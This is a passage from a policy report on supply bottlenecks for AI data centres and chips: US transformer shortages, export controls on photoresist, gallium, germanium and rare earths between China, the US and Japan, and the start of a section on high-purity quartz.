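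Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes grain-oriented steel. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* counts two American suppliers of electrical steel, but it includes the non-oriented kind, which is used mainly in motors. If the Cleveland-Cliffs mill stopped, American transformer makers would have to import grain-oriented steel, which Japan, South Korea, China and several European countries also make. NIAC reports that limits on foreign steel have already made imports more expensive. The United States imports about 80 percent of its large transformers, with their cores already inside, so losing the mill would directly threaten at most about a fifth of its supply.

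### Waits and prices since 2021

The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, which NIAC quotes. Wood Mackenzie put the range for large units at 80 to 210 weeks. NIAC heard from one American factory that new customers would have to wait five years.

AI did not start this shortage. Utilities were already replacing old equipment, as the average large transformer in service was 38 years old in 2020, and new wind and solar farms needed step-up transformers. An industry official told Utility Dive in 2024 that when discussion of the shortage began, "we weren't talking about data centers". Demand for step-up transformers rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116 percent for substation transformers, according to pv magazine (2026). Fortune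 describes the 274 percent increase as nearly tripling, but it means demand nearly quadrupled. Data centres mainly use substation transformers, so they added to the slower-growing category, though new power plants built to serve them also needed step-up transformers.

The average wait has grown much more slowly since 2024. A Wood Mackenzie survey in the second quarter of 2025 found averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, according to Foley. Supply Chain Connect and other publications repeated the 128-week figure in 2026 as if it were current. In September 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reported signs of improvement but still put waits at two to three years. The International Energy Agency reported waits of up to four years for large units in 2025, and analysts at the consulting firm PwC gave the same figure for high-capacity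 units in May 2026. The four-year figures are upper limits, so they don't contradict the averages.

Prices follow a similar pattern. NIAC found in mid-2024 that transformers cost 80 percent more than at the start of the pandemic, and the 2025 survey found that power transformer prices had risen about 77 percent since 2019. The two figures cover different equipment, but they suggest that most of the increase came before 2025. Steel and copper costs explain only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled. Like Ajinomoto and Nittobo, transformer makers have used their increased bargaining power to earn more money.

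Forecasts of the shortage differ widely. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply of power transformers would fall about 30 percent short in 2025. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that Dvorkin and Yao, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, expect shortages of grid equipment to begin as early as 2027. If demand stays high, they expect the country to be almost 15 percent short of transformers by 2030. The forecasters probably define a shortage differently, since a 30 percent shortage in 2025 is hard to reconcile with one that begins in 2027.

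The Johns Hopkins study is more useful for comparing scenarios. A trade disruption that removed up to 70 percent of materials from unstable partners would widen the transformer gap to about 25 percent. If demand grew only modestly, there would be no transformer gap, though other grid equipment would still be about 16 percent short. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the equipment shortfall, so its size depends heavily on whether companies build all the data centres they have announced.

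### Imports, tariffs and new factories

The US Department of Energy has estimated that American buyers acquired about 750 large power transformers in 2019 and imported roughly four-fifths of them. The imported share was about the same in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

American buyers are now ordering transformers from distant manufacturers. In March 2026 the Turkish company Astor Enerji announced contracts with four American companies for $769 million of transformers, to be shipped between 2026 and 2028, according to Kitco's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). South Korea's LS Electric had won a $312 million contract for 525-kilovolt units for one new data centre in the south-eastern United States. Liu's *Fortune Electric sees export-led growth* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Fortune Electric credits American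 AI projects with lifting its exports.

Several companies are investing in transformer manufacturing in the United States. Siemens Energy plans to spend $150 million to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (2025). Hitachi Energy will spend $528 million on a Mississippi plant that starts production in 2029, according to Kowalski's *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (2026). That plant will make units of up to 230 kilovolts, so it could not have filled LS Electric's order. Industrial Info Resources' *Investments in U.S. Transformer Manufacturing Aim to Meet Surging Demand* reports about $2 billion of such projects.

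NIAC wanted American factories to supply half of the country's large transformers by 2029, up from about 20 percent. The new plants will help, but RMI says recent investment has gone mostly into final assembly and has done little for supplies of steel, copper and aluminium. If the United States assembles more transformers without making more core steel, it will depend less on foreign factories but more on a single mill or on imported steel.

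Tariffs protect American transformer factories from foreign competitors but also raise the cost of their materials. Analysts expected the 50 percent copper tariff planned for August 2025 to make both imported and American-made transformers more expensive, according to T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand*. Buyers have few ways to avoid the extra cost, because moving all production to the United States would take years and billions of dollars, if it is feasible at all, according to Manufacturing Dive.

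### Transformer delays and grid-connection delays

A data centre can have all its transformers and still get no power. The local utility has to establish that its lines and power plants can carry the extra load, and may have to build new ones. Since these tasks can proceed at the same time as construction, the slowest one sets the opening date:

opening = max(B, L + I, G)

B is the time needed to put up the building, L the wait for transformers, I the time to install and test them, and G the time to get a grid connection. If the connection takes five years, getting the transformers a year sooner does not shorten the total time.

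News reports often fail to distinguish between the two. In late 2025, two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of nearly 100 megawatts, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply enough power. The main problem was grid capacity. NIAC describes another queue, in which proposed power plants with almost twice the country's existing generating capacity were waiting to connect. Many of those plants will never be built, and the figure does not measure how long data centres wait.

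Most of the delays NIAC attributes directly to missing transformers are in ordinary construction. Utilities in San Antonio and Oregon warned local developers of possible delays, and home builders also reported delays. Named AI data centres that opened late only because of a transformer are harder to find. Developers rarely disclose which part arrived late, and the largest developers can pay to avoid such delays.

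### A 1-gigawatt data centre

Suppose a company plans a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts from a 230-kilovolt line. Its transformers must carry slightly more than the power it consumes, about 1,053 megavolt-amperes (MVA) at a typical power factor of 0.95. If the company chooses 160 MVA units, the largest that Hitachi's Mississippi plant will make, it needs seven to carry the load, an eighth to keep the site running if one fails, and a ninth in storage.

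The stored unit becomes more valuable as the wait for a replacement grows. Suppose each transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. After one of the eight fails, the chance that at least one of the other seven fails before the replacement arrives is about 7 percent with a one-year wait and 19 percent with a three-year wait.

A site connected to a 525-kilovolt line would first have to lower the voltage to 230 kilovolts. That would take three more 500 MVA transformers plus two more spares, raising the total from nine to 14. Nine to 14 transformers equal about 1 to 2 percent of American purchases in 2019. Ten sites a year would need 90 to 140, enough to crowd out many other buyers.

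Each 160 MVA unit can deliver about 152 megawatts. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs draws 132 to 142 kilowatts, according to Supply Chain Connect. If a fifth of the site's power goes to cooling and other uses, one transformer can power roughly 62,000 GPUs.

Constructing a data centre building takes about two years, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The table shows how the opening date depends on when the company orders its transformers, assuming this construction time, three months to install and test the transformers, and a grid connection that is ready on time.

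| Transformers ordered | Two-year wait | Three-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| When construction starts | 3 months late | 15 months late |
| 12 months earlier | 9 months to spare | 3 months late |
| 15 months earlier | 12 months to spare | On time |

A 15-month delay could leave the company with older-generation accelerators unless it also postpones buying them. Partial deliveries would help, because with three transformers the site could supply about 304 megawatts while keeping one of them in reserve.

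An AI company can also afford to order before it is sure of needing the equipment. At the price LS Electric's customer paid, the transformers for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre would make up about 1 percent or less of the centre's cost, which is tens of billions of dollars. Chevron similarly ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before signing the agreement to supply Microsoft with their power, Global Data Center Hub reports. A utility has less freedom to order early, because state regulators may object if it commits customers' money to equipment for projects that aren't yet certain.

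Dvorkin expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium, so long waits are likely to hurt utilities more than the richest AI companies. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), he says households will face higher bills and less reliable power.

### Metcalf and North Hyde

Two failures at working substations had much shorter effects than these waits might suggest. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, near San Jose, California. Grid operators rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout. The company repaired the substation in about four weeks for more than $15 million.

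Federal regulators responded by requiring grid owners to identify and protect their most critical substations. Congress asked the Department of Energy to plan a national reserve of large transformers, but in 2017 the department recommended relying on the industry's own schemes for sharing spares. NIAC revived the idea in 2024, proposing a "virtual" reserve in which the government would buy transformers when factories had too few orders and release them when waits became too long. This would also keep factories busy during downturns, which might make their owners more willing to expand. But a reserve works best for common designs, which are rare among large transformers.

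Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer failed and caught fire at North Hyde, a 275-kilovolt substation in west London, and the substation lost all its supplies. The outage cut off 71,655 homes and businesses and part of Heathrow Airport's internal network, according to Modern Power Systems' *Root cause of North Hyde substation fire*. Heathrow closed because some critical systems had lost power, and no flights operated until about 6 p.m. on 21 March, according to Hello Rayo's *Heathrow shutdown*.

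Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) found that moisture had probably entered an insulated connector on the transformer and caused a short circuit. Oil samples had shown the moisture in July 2018, but nobody took adequate action. These findings point to poor maintenance, which more spares would not have corrected.

All but two customers had power again by 12:24 p.m. the next day, according to Energy Jobline. Engineers restored this supply without a new transformer because other equipment could take over the load. Energy Jobline also reports that three data centres "went dark", although another account says that nearby data centres managed the loss of power. Large data centres normally have backup batteries and generators. NESO's *North Hyde Review* notes that the British government is taking forward all of the review's recommendations, including better planning by essential services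 for a loss of power.

At both substations, the existing network gave operators other ways to deliver electricity. The network has less spare capacity until a replacement transformer arrives, so a long wait still matters. A new data centre without a transformer has no other power supply unless it generates its own.

### Transformers as a point of control

Transformer suppliers can single out an AI project more easily than suppliers of neon, photoresist or film can. A 1-gigawatt site needs a dozen or so enormous transformers, and the manufacturer has to know where they will go and what voltages they must handle. LS Electric, for example, knew that its 525-kilovolt units were for a data centre. Such orders may also help outsiders find undeclared facilities.

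Even so, the buyer's name may reveal little about whether a transformer will supply AI hardware. LS Electric's customer was a utility, not an AI company, and utilities also buy transformers for substations that serve homes, factories and data centres together. A rule against sales to AI developers would have to cover utilities that order on their behalf. Developers could also divide a project among several smaller sites.

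Withholding transformers would be difficult because many companies make them. The United States could restrict imports and domestic sales, but it could not cut off a foreign developer without help from other producing countries. China also has a large transformer industry. Cleveland-Cliffs is a poor means of control too, because it has a monopoly only in the United States, and a steel embargo would mainly harm American transformer factories.

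A restriction would also take effect slowly. If the United States banned new transformer orders for AI data centres in December 2026 and delivery took three years, the last transformers ordered before the ban would arrive in late 2029. Blocking delivery of existing orders would work sooner, but it would break contracts and leave manufacturers with custom machines that few other buyers could use. Neither measure would affect data centres already running.

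Developers would also have ways around it. Bitcoin miners have already converted some of their sites to AI, and closed factories and power plants may have usable grid connections. A company can also generate power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis while it waited for more grid power. Small generators can feed a site directly at a voltage its equipment can use. Large power plants usually need transformers, and big turbines also have long waits, so on-site generation is an easier workaround for a 100-megawatt site than for a 1-gigawatt one.

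The effect on everyone else depends on how the government designs the restriction. A general cut in transformer imports, or in the steel used to make transformers, would delay grid connections for homes and hospitals, and AI companies could outbid utilities for the remaining supply. A restriction only on sales to data centres could leave more transformers for utilities. But a government able to enforce that rule could instead refuse data centres a grid connection or building permit, without controlling transformer sales.

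## Export controls on chipmaking inputs between China and the US and its allies, 2022 to 2026

Several governments have restricted the materials and machine parts used to make AI chips, though none has yet withheld electrical transformers from an AI company. Since 2022, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have limited what their companies can sell to Chinese fabs, and China has limited exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths. In October 2025, China also issued a rule listing AI research among the uses its officials would review.

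### Allied controls on materials and parts

The American export rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chipmaking materials as well as AI accelerators and chipmaking machines. An exporter needed a licence to supply any American product, even a seal or a bottle of acid, if it knew that a Chinese fab would use the product to make advanced chips. Advanced chips included logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below and flash memory with 128 or more layers. The same requirement applied to parts for Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools.

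The same acid could therefore go to an older fab without a licence. This lets a government restrict only advanced production, but the control depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese company with old and new production lines can order material for the old line and use it in the new one.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023, and Dutch controls on advanced lithography machines followed in September. Nearly everything on the two lists is a machine, though an exception is the EUV pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the photomask. EUV photoresist was already on the common control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on sensitive exports. The Wassenaar list does not cover resist for argon fluoride (ArF) lasers. This resist matters more to China than EUV resist because Chinese fabs have no EUV machines.

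In December 2024 the United States also restricted some of the Chinese companies that might replace foreign suppliers. Rhodium Group's *MPER China Sanctions Tracker* lists the photoresist maker Jiangsu Nata and the specialty gas producer Shandong Feiyuan among the additions to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American products.

### The debate over parts for Chinese-made tools

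Chinese fabs can avoid some controls by buying Chinese machines. Naura, a state-backed maker of etching and deposition tools, rose from eighth in world equipment sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, and the number of Chinese toolmakers in the top 20 rose from one to three, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). The controls gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy from domestic toolmakers, but subsidies and a large home market also helped.

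These toolmakers still buy some of their valves, vacuum pumps, seals and gas-flow controllers abroad. In October 2025 a US congressional committee on competition with China recommended tighter limits on such parts. Supporters argue that a parts ban would slow the toolmakers, which are making the existing controls less effective. But many of the parts are hard to trace because they also go into other industrial equipment. A ban would also give Chinese parts makers the customers they need to improve.

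A ban would also need allied support, because Japanese and European companies make many of the parts. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that American equipment controls had slowed China's progress, but that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched them.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would pressure those allies to adopt limits comparable to America's on exporting and servicing equipment. The US government would have 150 days to assess whether they had done so, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. The bill also covers support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Restricting that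 support could work faster than banning new machines, since a fab that can't get replacement parts may lose existing capacity.

The Dutch government wants Congress to remove the bill from the annual defence legislation. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has an interest partly because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's key suppliers, are German.

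### Photoresist sales to China

On 7 November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke in parliament about a possible conflict over Taiwan, and China demanded that she retract her remarks. About 11 days later, Chinese social media users began claiming that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China.

Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, not photoresist, and that Mitsubishi Chemical makes only a raw material for it. It suspected stock speculators of spreading the story. Shares in Anhui Guofeng, one of the Chinese companies that investors associated with photoresist, rose 46.5 percent in four trading days.

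Media reports soon presented the rumour as more certain. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* cited Asia Times as its source for a complete halt, although Asia Times had called the claims unverified. It also said that industry insiders considered the halt "a settled matter", a phrase that other publications then repeated.

A real shortage may have been behind the rumor that Japan was curbing photoresist exports. Industry sources suggested that Shin-Etsu had too little capacity for krypton fluoride (KrF) photoresist, an older type, and had restricted supplies to smaller Chinese fabs, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025).

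Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied on 3 December 2025 that Japan had halted exports. Sources at the two largest Chinese contract chipmakers, SMIC and Hua Hong, told China Daily that no ban existed. The trade-control association CISTEC (2025) opens its review of Japanese export controls in 2025 with a list of the year's main changes, which does not include photoresist.

A second rumour, which spread in mid-2026, claimed that JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist and had withdrawn their engineers. It also put Chinese imports of Japanese chip photoresist in the first quarter at 111.3 tonnes, down 95 percent. *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (Shi, 2026) compared that figure with Chinese customs data, which show 5,075 tonnes in those three months and more than 8,900 tonnes from January to May, with no collapse.

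The customs figures rule out a general halt but not a selective one. They do not list ArF resist separately, and monthly imports varied by more than 460 tonnes, so the loss of a grade that fabs use in small quantities might not show. The Taiwanese opinion article *大陸不是南韓　日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026) claims that Japan has imposed such a selective halt, by lengthening licence reviews from 30 to 90 days and letting new ArF orders fall almost to zero. It attributes the longer reviews to a November 2025 revision of Japan's Export Trade Control Order, which it says put ArF and EUV resist under case-by-case approval. However, photoresist does not appear in CISTEC's opening list of that year's main changes. The article relies on a social media account for much of the rest. It also puts imports for the same five months at 21,100 tonnes, more than twice Shi's total, but likewise finds no decline.

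The best-supported conclusion is that Japan has not banned photoresist sales to China, though delays for particular customers remain possible. Japan has instead openly tightened control of manufacturing knowledge. In August 2026 it extended its technology-transfer rules to five more areas, including gallium nitride substrates and solder resist (the protective coating on circuit boards and chip packages), according to 观察者网's *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次还怕吗？* (2026).

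### What a photoresist cut-off could do

A halt in ArF photoresist supplies would threaten Chinese AI chip production more than the loss of most other chemicals, because photoresist deteriorates in storage and a fab cannot stockpile years' worth. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times gives the shelf life of advanced resists as three to six months, and a columnist cited by Asia Times gives six to 12 months.

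Chinese fabs now take six to 12 months to complete basic tests of a local photoresist, down from one to two years, a manufacturer said in 钛媒体's *海外光刻胶涨价潮起，国产验证周期从1-2年缩至6-12月*. If imports stopped, a fab with a full six-month stock and no tested alternative would face a supply gap of up to six months. With a three-month stock, the gap would be three to nine months.

Chinese suppliers are still small. Nata earned more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) from ArF resist in 2024, or about 0.2 percent of China's chip photoresist market, which Shi puts at $771 million. Estimates of Chinese suppliers' overall share in 2024 range from 10 to 15 percent, mostly in older grades. Articles in late 2025 cited a national target of 40 percent for 2026.

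Japan has reasons not to use this advantage. China accounts for about 28 percent of world demand for chip photoresist, by Shi's figures, and Japanese companies need that revenue to develop new grades. China could also cut off rare earths, as it did briefly during a territorial dispute in 2010. Takahide Kiuchi of Nomura Research Institute estimated that a one-year ban would cost Japan about 2.6 trillion yen, or $16.6 billion, the Inquirer reported.

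On 6 January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to buyers who would strengthen Japan's military, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* (2026). Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that by July, according to Chinese trade data, exports of various critical minerals to Japan had stalled, mainly those for the defence industry.

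China also used its position as a buyer. Fabs use the gas dichlorosilane to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japanese companies account for about 74 percent of world sales of the electronic grade, according to Geopolitechs' *China Launches Anti-Dumping Investigation into Japanese Semiconductor Materials Used in Chip Manufacturing*. In September 2026, during an anti-dumping investigation, China began requiring importers of the Japanese gas to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent, which can nearly double what they pay upfront (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). The gas is cheap enough that Chinese fabs can afford this, and the deposits help Chinese producers expand, so the measure may reduce China's dependence on Japan as well as punish it.

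### Gallium and germanium

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023. It had announced the requirement on 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its list of controlled machines. Exports of both metals stopped while companies waited for their first licences, then partly recovered.

On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States expanded its chip controls and Entity List, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published Announcement No. 46. It banned dual-use exports to the American military and, in principle, sales of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Chinese customs data had already shown no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so for these metals the ban mainly made an existing stoppage official.

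Prices outside China rose steeply. The price-reporting company Fastmarkets put germanium in Europe at almost $5,000 a kilogram in September 2025, up from just over $1,000 in early 2023. European gallium prices more than doubled over the same period, while buyers in China paid much less.

That price gap encouraged companies to send metal through other countries. US imports of germanium from Belgium rose in 2024 by roughly as much as imports from China fell. The rerouting is clearer for antimony. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in the almost three years before that, although neither country mines much antimony. One American trader told Reuters that he still bought about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China through shippers who labelled it as something else.

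China responded with a campaign against smuggling, but rerouting shipments is often practical because buyers need so little gallium. American companies together use about 19 tonnes a year, which would fit in a single lorry.

### The US Geological Survey's estimates of economic loss

In 2024, Nassar and colleagues at the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated what a complete stop in Chinese exports would cost. Their model first calculates how far prices would rise before demand fell to match the remaining supply, and which users would go without. It then uses data on what industries buy from one another to estimate how much GDP would be lost because of the metal shortage.

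They estimated that the United States would lose $3.1 billion from a gallium cut-off, $0.4 billion from a germanium cut-off and $3.4 billion from both together, or about 0.01 percent of American output. But gallium commonly sold for about $300 a kilogram before the controls. At that price, 19 tonnes costs less than $6 million, so the estimated loss from a gallium cut-off is more than 500 times the value of the metal. Akimitsu's argument about inputs that make up a tiny share of costs also implies that the loss would far exceed the input's value.

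The price forecasts are easier to check. The model predicted that prices would rise by more than 150 percent for gallium and 26 percent for germanium. Germanium's price rose by several hundred percent, even though some metal still reached American buyers. Military demand and a very small spot market may explain part of the difference, but the model probably underestimated how hard germanium is to replace quickly. Its GDP estimate for germanium may therefore also be too low.

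In 2025, USGS extended this approach to 84 minerals and more than 1,200 possible disruptions, and weighted each loss by its likelihood. The rare earths samarium, terbium and dysprosium ranked near the top.

### Rare-earth licences from April 2025

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs. The seven are samarium, dysprosium, terbium, gadolinium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covers many magnets that contain them, but China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) exempted electronic components and products made from those magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A finished server with magnets in its fans therefore needed no licence.

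The effects appeared within weeks. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about 75 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. Carmakers were affected first, as they had been after the 2011 earthquake. No large chipmaker reported a stoppage.

This difference reflects how chipmakers use the materials. Many of the uses relevant to AI hardware are in chipmaking machines, whose parts last months or years.

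| Material | Use in AI hardware or its production | Important uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power-conversion chips and some lasers for optical links | Radar, phone radio chips, LEDs |
| Germanium | Optical fibre and small amounts in advanced transistors | Night-vision lenses, satellite solar cells |
| Antimony | Little direct use, mainly flame retardants in plastics | Ammunition, batteries |
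| Tungsten | Contacts inside processors and memory | Cutting tools, ammunition |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in lithography machines and ion implanters | Electric cars, wind turbines, missiles |
| Samarium | Magnets in some chipmaking machines | Aircraft and missile parts |
| Yttrium | Protective linings for etching chambers | Jet engines, gas turbines |

Of these inputs, tungsten is the most directly involved in making processors, since fabs use it on every wafer. China has required licences for some tungsten products since February 2025. Prices of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6), the gas fabs use to deposit tungsten, surged in mid-2026 after a supply shock in Japan. *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026) also cites growing chip demand, low stocks and a lack of new capacity, so the price rise doesn't show how much effect Chinese licensing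 had.

The licences soon became a subject of trade talks. In late May 2025 the United States stopped sales of some chip-design software to China, then allowed them again in early July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth approvals. Later that month, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI accelerator that it had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal on magnets.

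If Lutnick was right, China used a cheap material to regain access to Nvidia's H20 AI chip. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, and some officials thought the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China also did not seem to value the H20 very highly. By October, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market and customs officers were inspecting shipments, according to the Financial Times as cited by Geopolitechs.

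### How Announcement No. 61 worked

On 29 September 2025, the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its restriction lists, affecting thousands of Chinese companies. On 9 October, China announced a large package of new controls, including Announcement No. 61, which applied to rare-earth products outside China. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) provides the text in English.

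An exporter outside China would first have checked whether its product was on the list, which includes samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, and parts and modules that contain these magnets. It also includes sputtering targets, blocks of metal whose atoms fabs knock loose to coat a wafer. An AI accelerator is none of these, so the rule did not generally require a Chinese licence for an Nvidia GPU. The rule affected GPUs mainly through the machines and materials used to make them.

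The exporter would then have checked for a connection with China. A licence was necessary if the product itself came from China. It was also necessary for a foreign-made product if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value:

value of listed Chinese rare earths / value of the product ≥ 0.001

A magnet module worth $2,000 would reach the threshold with $2 of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for foreign products with American content is 25 percent, or $500 here. A listed product could also need a licence even if it contained no Chinese material, if its maker had used Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling.

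Whether a product reaches the 0.1 percent threshold depends heavily on its total value. A $150 million lithography machine would need $150,000 worth of listed Chinese rare earths to reach it, probably more than its magnets contain. A spare magnet module for the same machine could reach it easily. ASML was already lobbying the Dutch and American governments about the rule, according to a person familiar with the company.

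MOFCOM would next have considered the user and the purpose. It would in principle have refused licences for foreign militaries, companies on China's control lists and their subsidiaries. It would have decided case by case on products for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same review would have applied to equipment and materials for making those chips, and to research and development of AI "with potential military uses".

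Geopolitechs notes that these categories resemble the American ones, but they are not identical. The American rules of 2022 set thresholds for both flash memory, at 128 layers, and DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM. A 256-layer limit applies to flash memory, so the memory clause did not directly cover HBM, although the logic clause covered all leading AI processors.

The AI clause was broad because most general AI systems have potential military uses, and vague because the announcement gave no test based on a system's size, abilities or safety. Case-by-case review would have left officials free to approve routine orders, delay a shipment during a dispute or ask who the final customer was. Japan's export licences for South Korea in 2019 had given Japanese officials similar discretion.

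Enforcement would have been difficult. Each supplier had to give the next buyer a declaration stating the Chinese rare-earth content as a percentage of the product's value. A manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers would have had to trace a few dollars' worth of metal through all of them. China had no customs officers at foreign ports, though it could punish a company that ignored the rule by refusing it further supplies.

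### The suspensions and what stayed in force

Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Trump and Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October package for a year from 7 November, and the main part of the gallium and germanium ban from 9 November. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, lowered one of its tariffs by 10 percentage points and dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff.

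The foreign-content and technology provisions of Announcement No. 61 were due to begin on 1 December 2025, so they never took effect. The provision on products from China had been in force for about a month.

When the year ended, both governments extended the arrangement briefly. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October package to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. On 24 November, China extended the gallium and germanium suspension to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

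| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military, December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for some tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products, February 2025 | In force |
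| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese October 2025 package, including Announcement No. 61 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, from 2022 | In force |

The older licensing requirements give China a good deal of power even during the truce. Officials can slow approvals for dysprosium or gallium without announcing a new policy, and they learn from the applications who uses each material. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) argues that the two-month extension does not settle the dispute and reminds buyers that China controls the supply.

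The United States has added controls on AI despite the truce. On 16 November 2026 it issued new rules on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). China still extended the gallium suspension eight days later.

### What each side obtained

China gained more from its mineral export controls than Japan did from its photoresist controls in 2019. It could withhold nearly all of the supply of some heavy rare earths, license exports by customer and cause stoppages before buyers could adapt. It also asked for concessions the United States could grant quickly, such as lower tariffs or a delay to a new rule. The Affiliates Rule has been on hold for more than a year, and China's threat is the most likely reason.

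The United States kept its central controls on advanced chips and equipment, however. Nearly all the measures that the two governments traded away in the autumn of 2025 were recent. At the time of the deal, the US Affiliates Rule was a month old and China's October package was three weeks old.

The United States obtained a more reliable supply of magnets and metals, and time to develop other sources, but China did not abandon its licensing system. Each side also learned that the other could retaliate. The United States can withhold little-known inputs such as high-purity quartz, or respond with tariffs, as Trump threatened to do.

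Some evidence suggests that China wanted more than trade concessions. The AI clause covered military uses, and China has kept its ban on dual-use exports to the American military throughout the truce. Both measures are consistent with concern about American military AI.

But the timing and terms suggest that China used the controls mainly for bargaining. It announced them ten days after the US Affiliates Rule, and a Commerce Ministry spokesman linked the two. Mayer Brown notes that the controls covered many commercial goods regardless of their importance to national security. China later suspended the AI clause along with rules on batteries and industrial diamonds, and it is not known to have asked for any limit on how American companies train or use AI.

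The American controls of 2022 were more clearly aimed at AI, because officials designed them to limit China's ability to train advanced systems for military use. The Trump administration later treated the H20 chip restrictions and the Affiliates Rule as things it could trade for magnets. If a government gives up a restriction on AI to obtain dysprosium, a metal used in such magnets, its need for the metal has influenced AI policy by weakening a control rather than creating one.

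## High-purity quartz and Hurricane Helene, 2024 to 2026

High-purity quartz is one of the few little-known chip inputs that come mainly from the United States. Crystal growers melt silicon in crucibles made from it. Two companies mine most of it around Spruce Pine, a town of about 2,200 people in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene halted both companies' operations there in September 2024. In 2026 an American consulting firm argued that this quartz gives the United States and its allies some bargaining power against China.

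### How a crystal grows in a crucible

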